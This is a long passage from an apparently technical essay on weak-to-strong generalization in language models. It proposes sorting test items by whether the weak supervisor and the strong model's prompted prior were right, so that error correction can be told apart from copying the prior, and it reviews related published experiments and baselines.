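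The weak point of the argument is its claim that the prior is right more often than the supervisor, which is easy to test on a benchmark but hard to test on the tasks that call for weak supervision. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) show how this claim can fail in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used a set of political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method they tried produced labels that tracked political leaning more closely than truth. When they added a sentence to math problems saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.

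They tested prompting methods and classifiers that read the model's activations, but not weak-to-strong training, so their results don't show that a self-trusting student would make the same mistakes. The results are still relevant because they show that a prior can consistently answer a different question from the one asked. A self-trusting student with such a prior would put those answers into its own training targets.

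### The argument that copying defeats the purpose

The opposing argument starts from what the supervisor is for:

1. The supervisor's labels are there to convey what people want, which a pretrained model cannot know unaided.
2. A reproduced answer would have been the same if the labels had carried no information.
3. It is therefore right only if the prior happens to answer the question people meant.
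4. On tasks that people can't check, they would not notice if it answered a different one.

Wen and colleagues built a task that illustrates the first step. They chose to prefer poems that mention the sun, but asked Llama 70B only which of two poems was better. Their method, which uses no outside labels, did no better than guessing. The model had no way of knowing about the preference, so trusting its own judgment more could not have helped.

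People can convey what they want in a prompt, but this works only if the model follows it. If the prompt had said to prefer poems about the sun, the model's prior would probably have been excellent, and a student that copied it would have done what people wanted. Labels are also an imperfect way to communicate, since a student can learn from them what the supervisor would say, mistakes included, instead of what the supervisor meant. In the experiment with political statements, however, the prompt asked for factual accuracy and the labels still tracked political leaning.

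The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. Copying the prior does the user no harm if the prior is about the intended question and is more accurate than the supervisor. If it is about a different question, copying it discards the information that could have revealed the mistake. Even harmless copying undermines a claim that weak supervision worked, because the user could have gotten the same answers with a prompt. Even someone who cares only about accuracy therefore has reason to find out whether the student corrected errors or copied its prior, since this indicates whether the method will still help when the prior is poor.

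### Answers already in the pretraining text

Experiments with today's models may make copying look safer than it will be with future models. One reason is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. The prior may be good on their tasks because people had already answered similar questions in the pretraining text. A future model's superhuman knowledge might not appear in that text. It might be latent, learned as a by-product of learning something else, and therefore harder to bring out with either a prompt or weak labels.

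This weakens the case that copying is harmless, because a prior that is reliable on questions people can answer may be much less reliable on questions they can't. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what people say, so it may be easy for them to imitate a human supervisor's errors. The students in the 2023 experiments had no comparable chance to learn what errors a small language model makes.

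The blog experiment is a partial reply, since the model's judgments were much better than those of the people who tried the task. But bloggers often mention their own gender, so the pretraining text may have contained much indirect evidence. Burns and colleagues ran a cleaner test in computer vision. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without class labels. The students became considerably more accurate than AlexNet. They had not been trained on class labels before the weak ones and could not have been prompted for an answer, so they had no prompted prior to reproduce. Weak labels can therefore bring out latent knowledge, at least in image recognition.

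## Splitting test items by which model was wrong

A student can improve on its supervisor on test items that its prior already got right, or on items that both its prior and the supervisor got wrong. Sorting the items by which model was wrong separates these two kinds of gain.

### Building the four groups

The method needs test items with known answers that neither model has trained on. For each item, the researcher records:

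1. the supervisor's answer
2. the strong model's prompted answer
3. the student's answer after training

Each item goes into one of four groups, depending on whether the supervisor's answer and the prompted answer are correct: both right, only supervisor right, only prior right, or both wrong. The sorting doesn't use the student's answer, so a researcher can fix the groups before training and use them to compare several students. Finally, the researcher counts how many items the student gets right in each group.

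The groups depend on the prompt, so the researcher should choose it in advance too. If a poor prompt makes the strong model miss an item it could have gotten right, the item moves from "both right" to "only supervisor right", or from "only prior right" to "both wrong". A student that later gets the item right seems to have learned the answer in training.

Take a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items. The supervisor is right on 700, the prompted model on 760 and the ceiling model on 850. Two students get the following numbers right:

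| Group | Items | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 560 | 550 |
| Only supervisor right | 140 | 0 | 100 |
| Only prior right | 200 | 200 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 760 | 760 |

Both students score 76% and have a PGR of 60/150 = 0.40. Student A gives the same answer as its prior on all 1,000 items. Student B departs from its prior on 240 items, correcting 120 of the prior's mistakes and making 120 new ones.

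### Gains and losses behind one score

The supervisor is right on every item in "both right" and "only supervisor right", so a student can only lose ground to it there. In the other two groups the supervisor is wrong on every item, so a student can only gain. Subtracting the supervisor's total from the student's therefore gives

student − supervisor = gained (only prior right) + gained (both wrong) − lost (only supervisor right) − lost (both right)

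where "gained" counts the student's right answers in a group and "lost" counts its wrong ones. For the two students, this is:

- Student A: 200 + 0 − 140 − 0 = 60
- Student B: 90 + 20 − 40 − 10 = 60

The equation is exact for any student, however it was trained, because it only rearranges the counts. Dividing each term by the gap between the ceiling and the supervisor, which is 150 items here, splits PGR into four parts:

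| Contribution to PGR | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
| Gained where only the prior was right | +1.33 | +0.60 |
| Gained where both were wrong | 0 | +0.13 |
| Lost where only the supervisor was right | −0.93 | −0.27 |
| Lost where both were right | 0 | −0.07 |
| PGR (before rounding the parts) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One of Student A's terms is larger than the whole gap, which is possible because the gap is a net figure. A model trained on correct labels gets many items right that the supervisor got wrong, but it usually also misses some that the supervisor got right, and the 150 is the difference. A researcher can sort the ceiling model's results into the same four groups to see how many items it gained and lost.

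### The score of a pure copier

A student that copies its prior on every item gains all of "only prior right", loses all of "only supervisor right" and changes nothing else. Its PGR is

copier's PGR = (only prior right − only supervisor right) / (ceiling − supervisor)

which is (200 − 140) / 150 = 0.40 in the example. The items that both models get right cancel out, so this is simply the prompted model's own PGR.

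When the prompted model is less accurate than the supervisor, the copier's PGR is negative. In that case, a student with a positive PGR can't have copied its prior on every item, but it may have copied selectively, for example by keeping its prior where the prior is confident and giving the supervisor's answer elsewhere. A blended target encourages this pattern, so a self-trusting student may beat both models without correcting any mistake they share.

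### Why the supervisor's errors are not enough

An obvious way to look for error correction is to test the student only on items the supervisor gets wrong. Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors, separately for items the supervisor got right and items it got wrong. On yes-or-no items, the less often a student agrees with the supervisor's errors, the more accurate it is on those items.

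In the example, the supervisor is wrong on 300 items. Student A gets 200 of them right (67%) and Student B gets 110 (37%). By this measure, Student A is far better at avoiding its supervisor's mistakes, even though it learned nothing from the weak labels. The ranking reverses on the 240 items that the prior gets wrong, where Student A scores 0% and Student B scores 50%.

Accuracy on supervisor-wrong items alone therefore rewards copying the prior. Switching to prior-wrong items alone would be a mistake, because that rewards copying the supervisor. A student that always gave the supervisor's answer would get 140 of the 240 prior-wrong items right (58%), beating Student B on this measure despite having a PGR of 0.

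Comparing a student's accuracy with its rate of agreement with the supervisor has the same weakness. In a few settings where the confidence loss worked best, Burns and colleagues found that students were right more often than they agreed with the supervisor. As they point out, such a student fits the correct answers better than the labels it trained on. But a pure copier shows the same pattern whenever "only prior right" is larger than "both wrong", so the pattern doesn't show that the student worked out the task. Student A, for example, agrees with its supervisor on 660 items, the 560 that both models get right and the 100 that both get wrong, and it is right on 760. Student B, which did learn from its labels, agrees with the supervisor on 840 items and doesn't show the pattern.

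### What each group can show

When both models are right, we can't tell much about where a student's right answer came from, because the weak labels and the prior favor the same answer. Wrong answers are more informative, since many of them would mean that training had damaged answers either source would have supplied. Student B got only 10 of these 560 items wrong.

The harm from self-trust is clearest on items where only the supervisor is right. When these are yes-or-no items, every wrong answer matches the student's prior. Student A kept all 140 of its prior wrong answers. Student B's 100 right answers differ from its prior, so training must have changed them. But Student B could have gotten these items right either by learning the task or by learning to predict its supervisor.

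Both students made most of their gains on items where only the prior was right, which is the hardest group to interpret. A student that answers correctly here may have kept its prior answer or learned the answer from labels on similar items. Wrong answers are easier to interpret, because the student has replaced its right answer with the supervisor's wrong one. Student B did this on 110 of 200 items, which suggests it learned to imitate many of its supervisor's errors.

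The items on which the two models disagree also show whether a student can distinguish good supervision from bad. Student B gives the supervisor's answer on 71% of these items when the supervisor is right (100 of 140) and on 55% when the supervisor is wrong (110 of 200). This 16-point difference means that Student B follows the supervisor somewhat selectively. Student A never gives the supervisor's answer on these items, so its difference is 0. A student that always gave the supervisor's answer would also have a difference of 0. High accuracy in one group can therefore reflect just a general preference for one source.

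Student B correctly answered 20 items that both models got wrong. These answers are the best evidence that it corrected errors, although chance changes in its answers, practice with the format or mistakes in the answer key could account for some of them. This group of items is often small and likely to be hard, so a low score on it is weak evidence that the student corrected nothing elsewhere.

Even with all four groups, a researcher can only give a range for the number of supervisor errors a student corrected. If Student B's 20 are genuine, its total is between 20 and 110, depending on how many of its 90 right answers in "only prior right" it learned from the labels. Student A's total is probably close to 0. It could be as high as 200, but a student that had learned 200 answers from the labels would be unlikely to keep every one of its prior's 240 mistakes.

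### Tasks with more than two answers

When the supervisor and the prior are both wrong on a yes-or-no item, they must give the same answer. On items with more than two options, such as the chess puzzles, they can give different wrong answers.

When two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a test with four options per question, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another test, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

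If the 60% figure applied to the example, the supervisor and the prior would share a wrong answer on about 60 of the 100 "both wrong" items and have different wrong answers on the other 40. It makes sense to report these two groups separately, because a student's own wrong answer shows which source it followed only when the supervisor's and the prior's differ. In that case, the student's answer can match the supervisor's, the prior's or neither.

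Goel and colleagues count different wrong answers as disagreement for a similar reason. Error consistency, an older measure of similarity, depends only on whether each model is right or wrong, so two models that were always wrong would count as perfectly consistent even if they never gave the same answer.

Having more than two answer options also complicates the groups where only one model is right. A student that misses an item in "only supervisor right" may have kept its prior's mistake or made a new one. The equation for the student's gain still works, because it uses only whether answers are right or wrong, but a count of errors no longer measures how often the student stuck to its prior. To measure that, the researcher needs to save the actual answers as well as whether they were right.

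### A perfect chooser

Suppose someone could look at the supervisor's answer and the prior's answer and always pick a right one whenever either was right. This perfect chooser would get 560 + 140 + 200 = 900 items right, which is 50 more than the ceiling, and its PGR would be 200/150 = 1.33.

The ceiling can be lower because a strong model trained on correct labels may still miss items that the supervisor gets right. In the example, the ceiling model must miss at least 50 items that the supervisor or the prompted model gets right.

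Goel and colleagues found a gap of this kind in real models, although they combined the supervisor with the ceiling model instead of the prompted model. Before weak-to-strong training, the strong models averaged 75.1% accuracy. Fine-tuning them on correct labels added 11.2 percentage points. Counting an item as right whenever either the fine-tuned model or the supervisor was right added 14.1 points.

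A perfect chooser is a useful reference point, but it needs the answer key. Choosing at random would give 730 right answers in the example, and always choosing the prior would give 760. Realistic methods can be much closer to these figures than to 900. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that at least one was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model was right on 90.5%, and a majority vote on 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often favored a shared mistake. Having 15 models makes it easier for at least one to be right, so the gap would probably be smaller with two.

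A student might also exceed the 900 if it learns something general from the labels that lets it get items right that both models missed. No chooser could get those items right on a yes-or-no test.

### Language models given conflicting documents

Researchers who study how language models use outside information face the same measurement problem. Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. If a document contradicts what the model would otherwise have said, the model may be right to follow it or to ignore it.

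In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news. They asked each question without a document to record the model's prior answer, then asked it again with a document that contained the answer. They also made versions of each document with errors that ranged from subtle to absurd. Here the document corresponds to the weak supervisor, and the model's answer with the document to the trained student's answer.

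One question asked for the maximum daily dose of a drug, which is 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20. It answered 30 when the document gave the correct dose and 45 when the document gave 45, but it answered 20 when the document gave 300. In the last two cases, the prior and the document were both wrong but gave different numbers, so the answer shows which one the model followed.

Wu and colleagues included both cases where only the document was right and cases where only the model's prior was right. They point out that if a test contains only wrong documents, a model can score perfectly by ignoring every document. Student A's 67% on supervisor-wrong items has the same problem in weak-to-strong training, because a student could score well on those items by ignoring its supervisor.

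In their results, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave the document's answer equally often when only the document was right, about 90% of the time. When only the prior was right, Claude Opus adopted the document's error 31% of the time and GPT-4o 61%. A test with only correct documents would have shown almost no difference between the two models. Claude Opus also gave an answer that matched neither source in 10% of the cases where only its prior was right, so rejecting the document didn't always mean keeping the prior.

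They then tried a simple form of self-trust. For each question, they ranked the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document against its usual confidence in each condition, and kept the prior answer if its confidence ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. On their measure, errors from adopting a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors from keeping a wrong prior rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. Replacing answers with the prior at random, at the same rate of wrongly kept priors, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%. The model's confidence therefore helped identify which source was right, but trusting the prior more still caused more errors on questions where only the document was right.

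The gain in total accuracy depends on the mix of items. Wu and colleagues deliberately included far more wrong documents than a model would normally encounter, and they warn that their overall rates don't describe ordinary use. PGR also depends on the mix, which is a weakness when researchers compare tasks. If "only supervisor right" had 200 items and "only prior right" had 140, with the gap to the ceiling still 150, a student with Student B's accuracy in each group would get about 776 items right against the supervisor's 760. Its PGR would be about 0.11 instead of 0.40, and a pure copier's would be −0.40. The accuracy in each group is a better basis for comparing students across tasks, while the four PGR terms explain the score on one task.

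### People advised by AI

The closest match to the four-way split comes from research on people making decisions with AI advice. In this research, appropriate reliance means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Earlier studies often measured it from only the advice and the final decision. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue that this is not enough because a person who agrees with right advice may have reached the same decision without it. They therefore ask people to decide before seeing the advice and again afterward.

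A person's first decision corresponds to the prompted prior, the advice to the supervisor's answer and the final decision to the student's answer. Each can be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues use the four in which the first decision and the advice differ in correctness, and define two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of right final decisions when only the advice was right. In the example, this is accuracy on "only supervisor right", which is 0% for Student A and 71% for Student B.
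- Relative self-reliance is the share of right final decisions when only the person was right. This is accuracy on "only prior right", which is 100% for Student A and 45% for Student B.

They also show that for a person with AI advice to outperform the AI alone, the person must gain more items by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting correct advice. This is the same sum of gains and losses as in the equation for the student's lead over its supervisor, provided that no answers change where the person and the AI initially agree.

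In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half the advice they received was wrong by design. Without explanations for the advice, people who were initially wrong adopted right advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance), and people who were initially right kept their answer against wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). There were only two possible answers, so they adopted the wrong advice the other 28% of the time. The similar adoption rates of 30% and 28% suggest that people hardly distinguished between good and bad advice, and mostly kept their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 72% as a sign that people were good at recognizing wrong advice.

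Another group saw the words that had influenced the AI's judgment. Their relative AI reliance rose to 39%, a borderline significant increase, while their relative self-reliance was 69%, not a statistically significant change. They therefore followed right advice about 8 points more often than wrong advice, up from less than 2. This is some evidence that the explanations made people more selective, but their overall accuracy was still only 56%.

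Other studies show how a single rate can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people followed right advice more often when its explanation included examples than when it only listed influential features. They were also worse at rejecting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Reporting only one of these results would have made the examples look either helpful or harmful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the higher score is not evidence that people got better at telling them apart.

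Researchers have not settled on one way to classify reliance. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten used the older approach, which ignores the first decision, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a scheme that names all eight combinations separately, including a right final decision after both the person and the advice were wrong.

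Schemmer and colleagues leave that combination out because they consider it collaboration, not reliance. A weak-to-strong study has to include it, because a right answer that neither source gave is the best evidence of error correction in the split. The measurement is easier with models in one respect, because recording a model's prompted answer leaves its weights unchanged and so doesn't affect later training. Asking people to decide first can make them stick to their answer, which may have lowered relative AI reliance in the hotel experiment.

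The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the student sees. People and chatbots receive advice about the question they are answering, but a weak-to-strong student never sees the supervisor's answer to a test item and can match it only by generalizing from labels on other items. Student B's 71% on items where only the supervisor was right therefore measures how well training on other items prepared it to answer questions its prior got wrong, rather than how willing it was to take advice.

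## What published splits have found

Two published weak-to-strong experiments sorted test items in ways close to the four-way split. Burns and colleagues separated the items their supervisor got right from those it got wrong. Goel and colleagues also took a strong model's answers into account, but they had fine-tuned that model on correct labels instead of only prompting it. In both experiments, students disagreed with their supervisors more often where the supervisors were wrong. Neither result shows whether students replaced the supervisors' answers with ones they already had.

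### Larger students copied fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that students trained with plain fine-tuning often agreed with their supervisors on noticeably more test items than the supervisors got right, so the students must have shared some of the supervisors' errors. This happened with every type of task and every model size.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones did, and the difference was greatest on items the supervisor got wrong. This surprised the researchers, because training rewards agreement and a larger model has more capacity to fit the labels. They suggest that pretrained models may have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited training data.

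The confidence loss reduced agreement further, mainly on the supervisor's mistakes.

Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on the chatbot responses often rose at first, then fell well before it had seen every example once. On the language tasks, the team used the correct answers to find the best time to stop training. For large gaps between the models, this gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than stopping when the student best matched the weak labels. With the confidence loss, the difference was only about 5 points. So late in training, plain students lost right answers that self-trusting students mostly kept. Some of those answers may have come from the weak labels earlier in training, and others from pretraining.

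### A better prior would give the same pattern

On yes-or-no items that the supervisor gets wrong, the student's rate of agreement with the supervisor equals the student's error rate, so it falls whenever the student gets more of those items right, for whatever reason.

Larger models are usually more accurate before they see any weak labels. If students of every size ignored the labels and repeated their prompted answers, the larger ones would probably still agree with fewer of the supervisor's errors. The trend with size could therefore come from either better learning or a better prior.

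A student can make the same error as its supervisor without having copied it. Two models of similar size would miss many of the same hard questions even if both had trained on correct labels. Agreement on errors therefore overstates imitation, especially when the supervisor and student are close in size.

The effect of the confidence loss looks more informative, because the drop in agreement was mostly on the supervisor's mistakes. But an accurate prior could produce that too. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of items, and compare a plain student with the same model's prompted answers:

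| | Plain student agrees with supervisor | Prompted model agrees with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 95% | 90% |
| Supervisor wrong | 70% | 30% |

If the confidence loss only returned the student to its prompted answers, its agreement with the supervisor would fall by 5 points where the supervisor is right and by 40 points where it is wrong. That would look like a student that had learned to spot its supervisor's mistakes. The 7% of items where the supervisor is right and the prompted model is wrong would distinguish the two cases, because a student that had returned to its prior would miss all of them. Identifying these items requires the prompted answers.

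### Random errors and systematic errors

Burns and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the student had no earlier answers to rely on. They recorded a language model's internal activations on science questions and trained linear classifiers to predict the right answers from those activations. Each supervisor could use only some of the activations' features. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce its supervisor exactly.

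With labels from these supervisors, students improved very little and agreed with their supervisors substantially more often than the supervisors were right. The team then flipped correct labels at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels. In a third version, the team added random errors to one supervisor's labels. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, which suggests that it filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

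This is good evidence of error correction, because the linear classifiers had no prompted prior to reproduce. But it mainly shows that students can correct random errors. A real supervisor's mistakes depend on the item, and a student may learn to predict many of them.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical account that fits these results. They consider a student that learns a linear function of fixed features, and measure accuracy by squared error. In the simplest case, the supervisor's error has two parts, one that the student can represent and one that it can't. With unlimited data, the student inherits only the first part:

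student's error = A + inherited error

supervisor's error = inherited error + filtered error

Here A is the error the student would have after training on correct labels. Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the student beats its supervisor when the filtered error is larger than A. In one of the paper's examples, the weak supervision has an average error of 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the larger component of the supervisor's error.

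The theory also shows why a supervisor's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much its student will correct. But the theory covers students that start from zero. Li and Cai note that any other starting point adds an offset that needs separate treatment. For a self-trusting student, that offset would include the prior.

### Four groups sorted with a fine-tuned model

Goel and colleagues came closer to the four-way split. They paired four supervisors of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained all 12 pairs on 15 yes-or-no language tasks from the 2023 experiments. They used the confidence loss, so all the students were self-trusting.

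As in the 2023 experiments, the supervisor trained on the first half of the data and labeled the second half for the student. To sort the items, the team also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels from the first half. Neither the supervisor nor this copy had trained on the second half, so the team could sort the student's training items as well as its test items.

The table gives the student's accuracy in each group, averaged over the 12 pairs and rounded:

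| Which model was right | Student's accuracy on its training items | Student's accuracy on test items |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98% | 97% |
| Only the fine-tuned strong model | 56% | 72% |
| Only the supervisor | 59% | 42% |
| Neither | 9% | 12% |

The team concludes that students fall back on their initial priors more often on new items. On training items where the two models disagreed, the student gave the supervisor's answer 59% of the time when the supervisor was right and 44% of the time when it was wrong. On test items, these rates fell to 42% and 28%, but the gap between them hardly changed, going from about 15 points to about 14. Students were therefore less likely to follow their supervisors on new items, but about equally good at telling right supervision from wrong.

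It is less clear whether the students were falling back on their priors, because the team compared them with the fine-tuned strong model, whose answers may differ from those the students would have given before training.

All the students were trained with the confidence loss, so the split doesn't show how much self-trust contributed. EleutherAI found only weak evidence that the loss helped a student of similar size.

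### Right where only the strong model was right

Students were right on 71.9% of the test items that only the fine-tuned strong model got right. Goel and colleagues attribute this to elicitation because the supervisor was wrong on these items. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't distinguish between students keeping a right answer they had before training and learning one from weak labels on other items.

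In the same experiment, the supervisor averaged 79.2% accuracy, the fine-tuned strong model averaged 86.3%, and at least one of them was right on 89.2% of items. So this group, the items that only the strong model got right, made up about 10% of the total, and students answered about 70% of them correctly.

If the prompted model had been right on 8 of the 10 points, copying the prior could account for all 7. If it had been right on only 3, the student must have gained at least 4 in training. The published split is compatible with either case.

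### Right where only the supervisor was right

Students were right on 42.2% of the test items that the supervisor got right and the strong model fine-tuned on correct labels got wrong. Goel and colleagues say this can only come from knowledge the students acquired from their supervisor. If they are right, weak labels can teach a strong model things that correct labels did not bring out.

The student's 42.2% accuracy on the items the strong model missed is below the 50% it would get by guessing on yes-or-no items. That doesn't by itself rule out learning from the supervisor, because a model similar to the strong model might do worse than chance on these items. The relevant baseline is how often another copy of the strong model would get them right without the supervisor's help.

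The team provides part of the answer. When they fine-tuned models on correct labels from the second half of the data instead of the first, about 11% of predictions flipped. They use this to explain why students were right on 12% of the items that both models got wrong. The same explanation could apply where only the supervisor was right, as a rough calculation shows:

1. The fine-tuned strong model was wrong on 13.7% of test items. The supervisor was right on about 2.9% of all items within that group and wrong on the other 10.8%.
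2. Students were right on 42.2% of the 2.9% and about 12% of the 10.8%. Together, that is about 2.5% of all items.
3. If retraining flips 11% of answers without changing total accuracy, half the flips turn wrong answers into right ones. That is 5.5% of all items.

Retraining could therefore fix about twice as many of the strong model's errors as the students did. The 11% covers both supervisors and strong models, so the rate for strong models alone may be lower, but about 5% would be enough to match the students' rate.

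The flips would have to be much more common where the supervisor was right than where both models were wrong, which is plausible. Items that a smaller model gets right are probably easier on average, and the strong model may have missed many of them narrowly, so a second copy could get them right without learning anything from the supervisor. The 12% on items that both models missed is therefore not a fair estimate of chance for the other items.

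Some variation between pairs suggests the labels did matter. Students supervised by phi-2 were right on 46% of the items that only their supervisor got right, compared with 40% to 41% for the other three supervisors. They were also slightly more likely to follow their supervisor when it was wrong. But the items in these groups differ for each supervisor, so the variation may partly reflect the items.

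A better control would be to train a second copy of the strong model on correct labels again, using a different random seed and the student's half of the data, and score it on the same four groups. If this copy got 20% of the "only supervisor right" items right, the student's 42% would be good evidence that it learned from the supervisor. If the copy got 40%, almost none of the student's score would have to come from the supervisor.

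### The score of a student that kept its initial answers

Goel and colleagues also report how accurate the strong models were before weak-to-strong training. Averaged over all tasks and pairs, the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model before weak-to-strong training | 75.1% | −0.58 |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | 0 |
| Student | 82.5% | 0.46 |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% | 1 |

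The PGR values are calculated from average accuracies, so they may differ from the average of the PGRs on individual tasks. If the ceiling were 89.2%, the share of items that either the supervisor or the fine-tuned strong model got right, the student's PGR would fall to 0.33.

A student that kept all its initial answers would have scored −0.58. The actual students did far better, so they did not simply copy those answers, though they may have copied selectively.

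The team measured the 75.1% initial accuracy by training a classifier head, a small output layer that turns the model's internal activations into a yes-or-no answer. Prompting the model instead might have produced a higher or lower score.

The team dropped three weaker supervisors because training on their labels made the strong model less accurate on some tasks. In those cases, the supervisor was less accurate than the strong model had been before that training. The published averages therefore describe supervision that was already fairly good, and they leave out the cases where a student would have had the most to gain from trusting itself.

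### Measuring how similar two models are

The same study introduced a measure of similarity called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were independent:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as their accuracies predict, and a higher score means their mistakes overlap more. The observed agreement uses probabilities instead of final answers. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.7, their agreement on that item is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. The expected agreement uses the average probability each model gives to right answers.

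A simpler version uses only the final answers. In the earlier example with 1,000 items, the supervisor was right on 70% and the prompted model on 76%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 60.4% of items. They agreed on 66%, so CAPA is (0.66 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604), or about 0.14.

Goel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.85 between this similarity and the student's gain over its initial accuracy. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the supervisor and the initial student. The weaker correlation is still statistically significant, but similarity varied little between pairs of models on the same task, so the 180 training runs provide closer to 15 independent comparisons than 180.

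More capable models also tend to share more errors. The team analyzed 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, divided them into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and more steeply among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty didn't explain much of this rise, since similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions.

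If supervisors and students also become more alike, there will be fewer items on which one can correct the other. Suppose the supervisor and the prompted model keep accuracies of 70% and 76%, but now agree on 800 of the 1,000 items instead of 660. The groups change as follows:

| Group | Agree on 660 items | Agree on 800 items |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 630 |
| Only supervisor right | 140 | 70 |
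| Only prior right | 200 | 130 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 170 |

A perfect chooser would now get 830 items right instead of 900. But a student that copied its prior would still get 760, with a PGR of 0.40. Greater similarity reduces what a student can gain by combining the two sources, but not the score it can get by ignoring the supervisor. The trend in the 130 models is only indirect evidence that this will happen, because it comes from comparing models of similar ability.

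### No published split uses prompted answers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have sorted weak-to-strong test items by the strong model's prompted answers. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) split items by what each model "knows", counting an item as known if a model fine-tuned on correct labels gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.75. This threshold excludes narrow successes, so the "unknown" group includes items the model gets right with a probability of, say, 0.6. As in the split by Goel and colleagues, the strong model has already trained on correct labels.

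Newer methods that combine the two sources would be good candidates for a four-way split. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports higher PGRs than the confidence loss on all three main tasks, with both supervisors. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions with GPT-2 as the supervisor, PGR was −0.11 with the confidence loss and 0.15 with the paper's method. But PGR alone doesn't show whether the method helped the student correct errors or just keep more of its right answers.

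One method from the 2026 experiment with AI researchers comes even closer. As Wen and colleagues describe it, the method prompts the strong model with several wordings and with the two responses in both orders. It then estimates how reliable each weak label is, partly from whether the prompted answers agree with it. If the label looks unreliable, the method trains on the prompted answer instead. It reached a PGR of 0.78 on chat preferences.

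The same method brought no significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think the model's prompted preferences were too weak to correct the labels. This suggests that the method depends heavily on a good prior, although they tried only one simple way of asking for those preferences. Wen and colleagues also ran a zero-shot baseline on the three sets of tasks in their main experiment. Matching its answers item by item with those of the supervisors and students would be enough to produce the missing split.

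## Comparing the student with the prompted model and other baselines

Until someone publishes results split by the prompted model's answers, much of the evidence about a student's gains must come from total scores. PGR compares the student only with its supervisor and the ceiling. A self-trusting student also benefits from its prior and from the training process, so researchers need baselines that leave out one or more of these influences.

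### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | Uses the supervisor | Uses the student's own answers | Involves training | If the student does no better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | No | Yes | No | A prompt would have been enough |
| Same model trained only on its own predictions | No | Yes | Yes | The supervisor added nothing |
| Same model trained only on weak labels | Yes | Only as a starting point | Yes | Self-trust added nothing |
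| Supervisor and prior averaged at test time | Yes | Yes | No | Training on the blend added nothing |

Here "nothing" means no gain in total accuracy. Two models with the same total can still get different items right, so it helps to score every baseline in the same four groups as the student.

The prompted model is the easiest baseline to run and the easiest to get wrong, because a careless prompt makes any student look better by comparison. Researchers should put as much effort into the prompt as into the training method, and should choose the prompt using items outside the test set.

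Training the model on its own predictions corresponds to α = 1 in the blended target. This baseline gives the model the same practice with the format as the student, but no information from the supervisor. In a related experiment, EleutherAI trained students on weak labels, then ran two rounds of having them relabel the training data and training on the new labels. Accuracy did not consistently improve. But these students had already learned from a supervisor, so the result shows only that extra rounds of self-training added little. EleutherAI also warns that many more rounds might lead a student toward whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

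The best-known result for the confidence loss compares it with training only on weak labels (α = 0). This comparison shows that self-trust raised accuracy, but it doesn't show whether the student corrected the supervisor's errors or kept more of its own prior, since either would raise accuracy above that of plain training.

### An average that needs no training

The last baseline in the table takes the supervisor's probability w and the prompted model's probability p on each test item and answers according to

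(1 − α)w + αp

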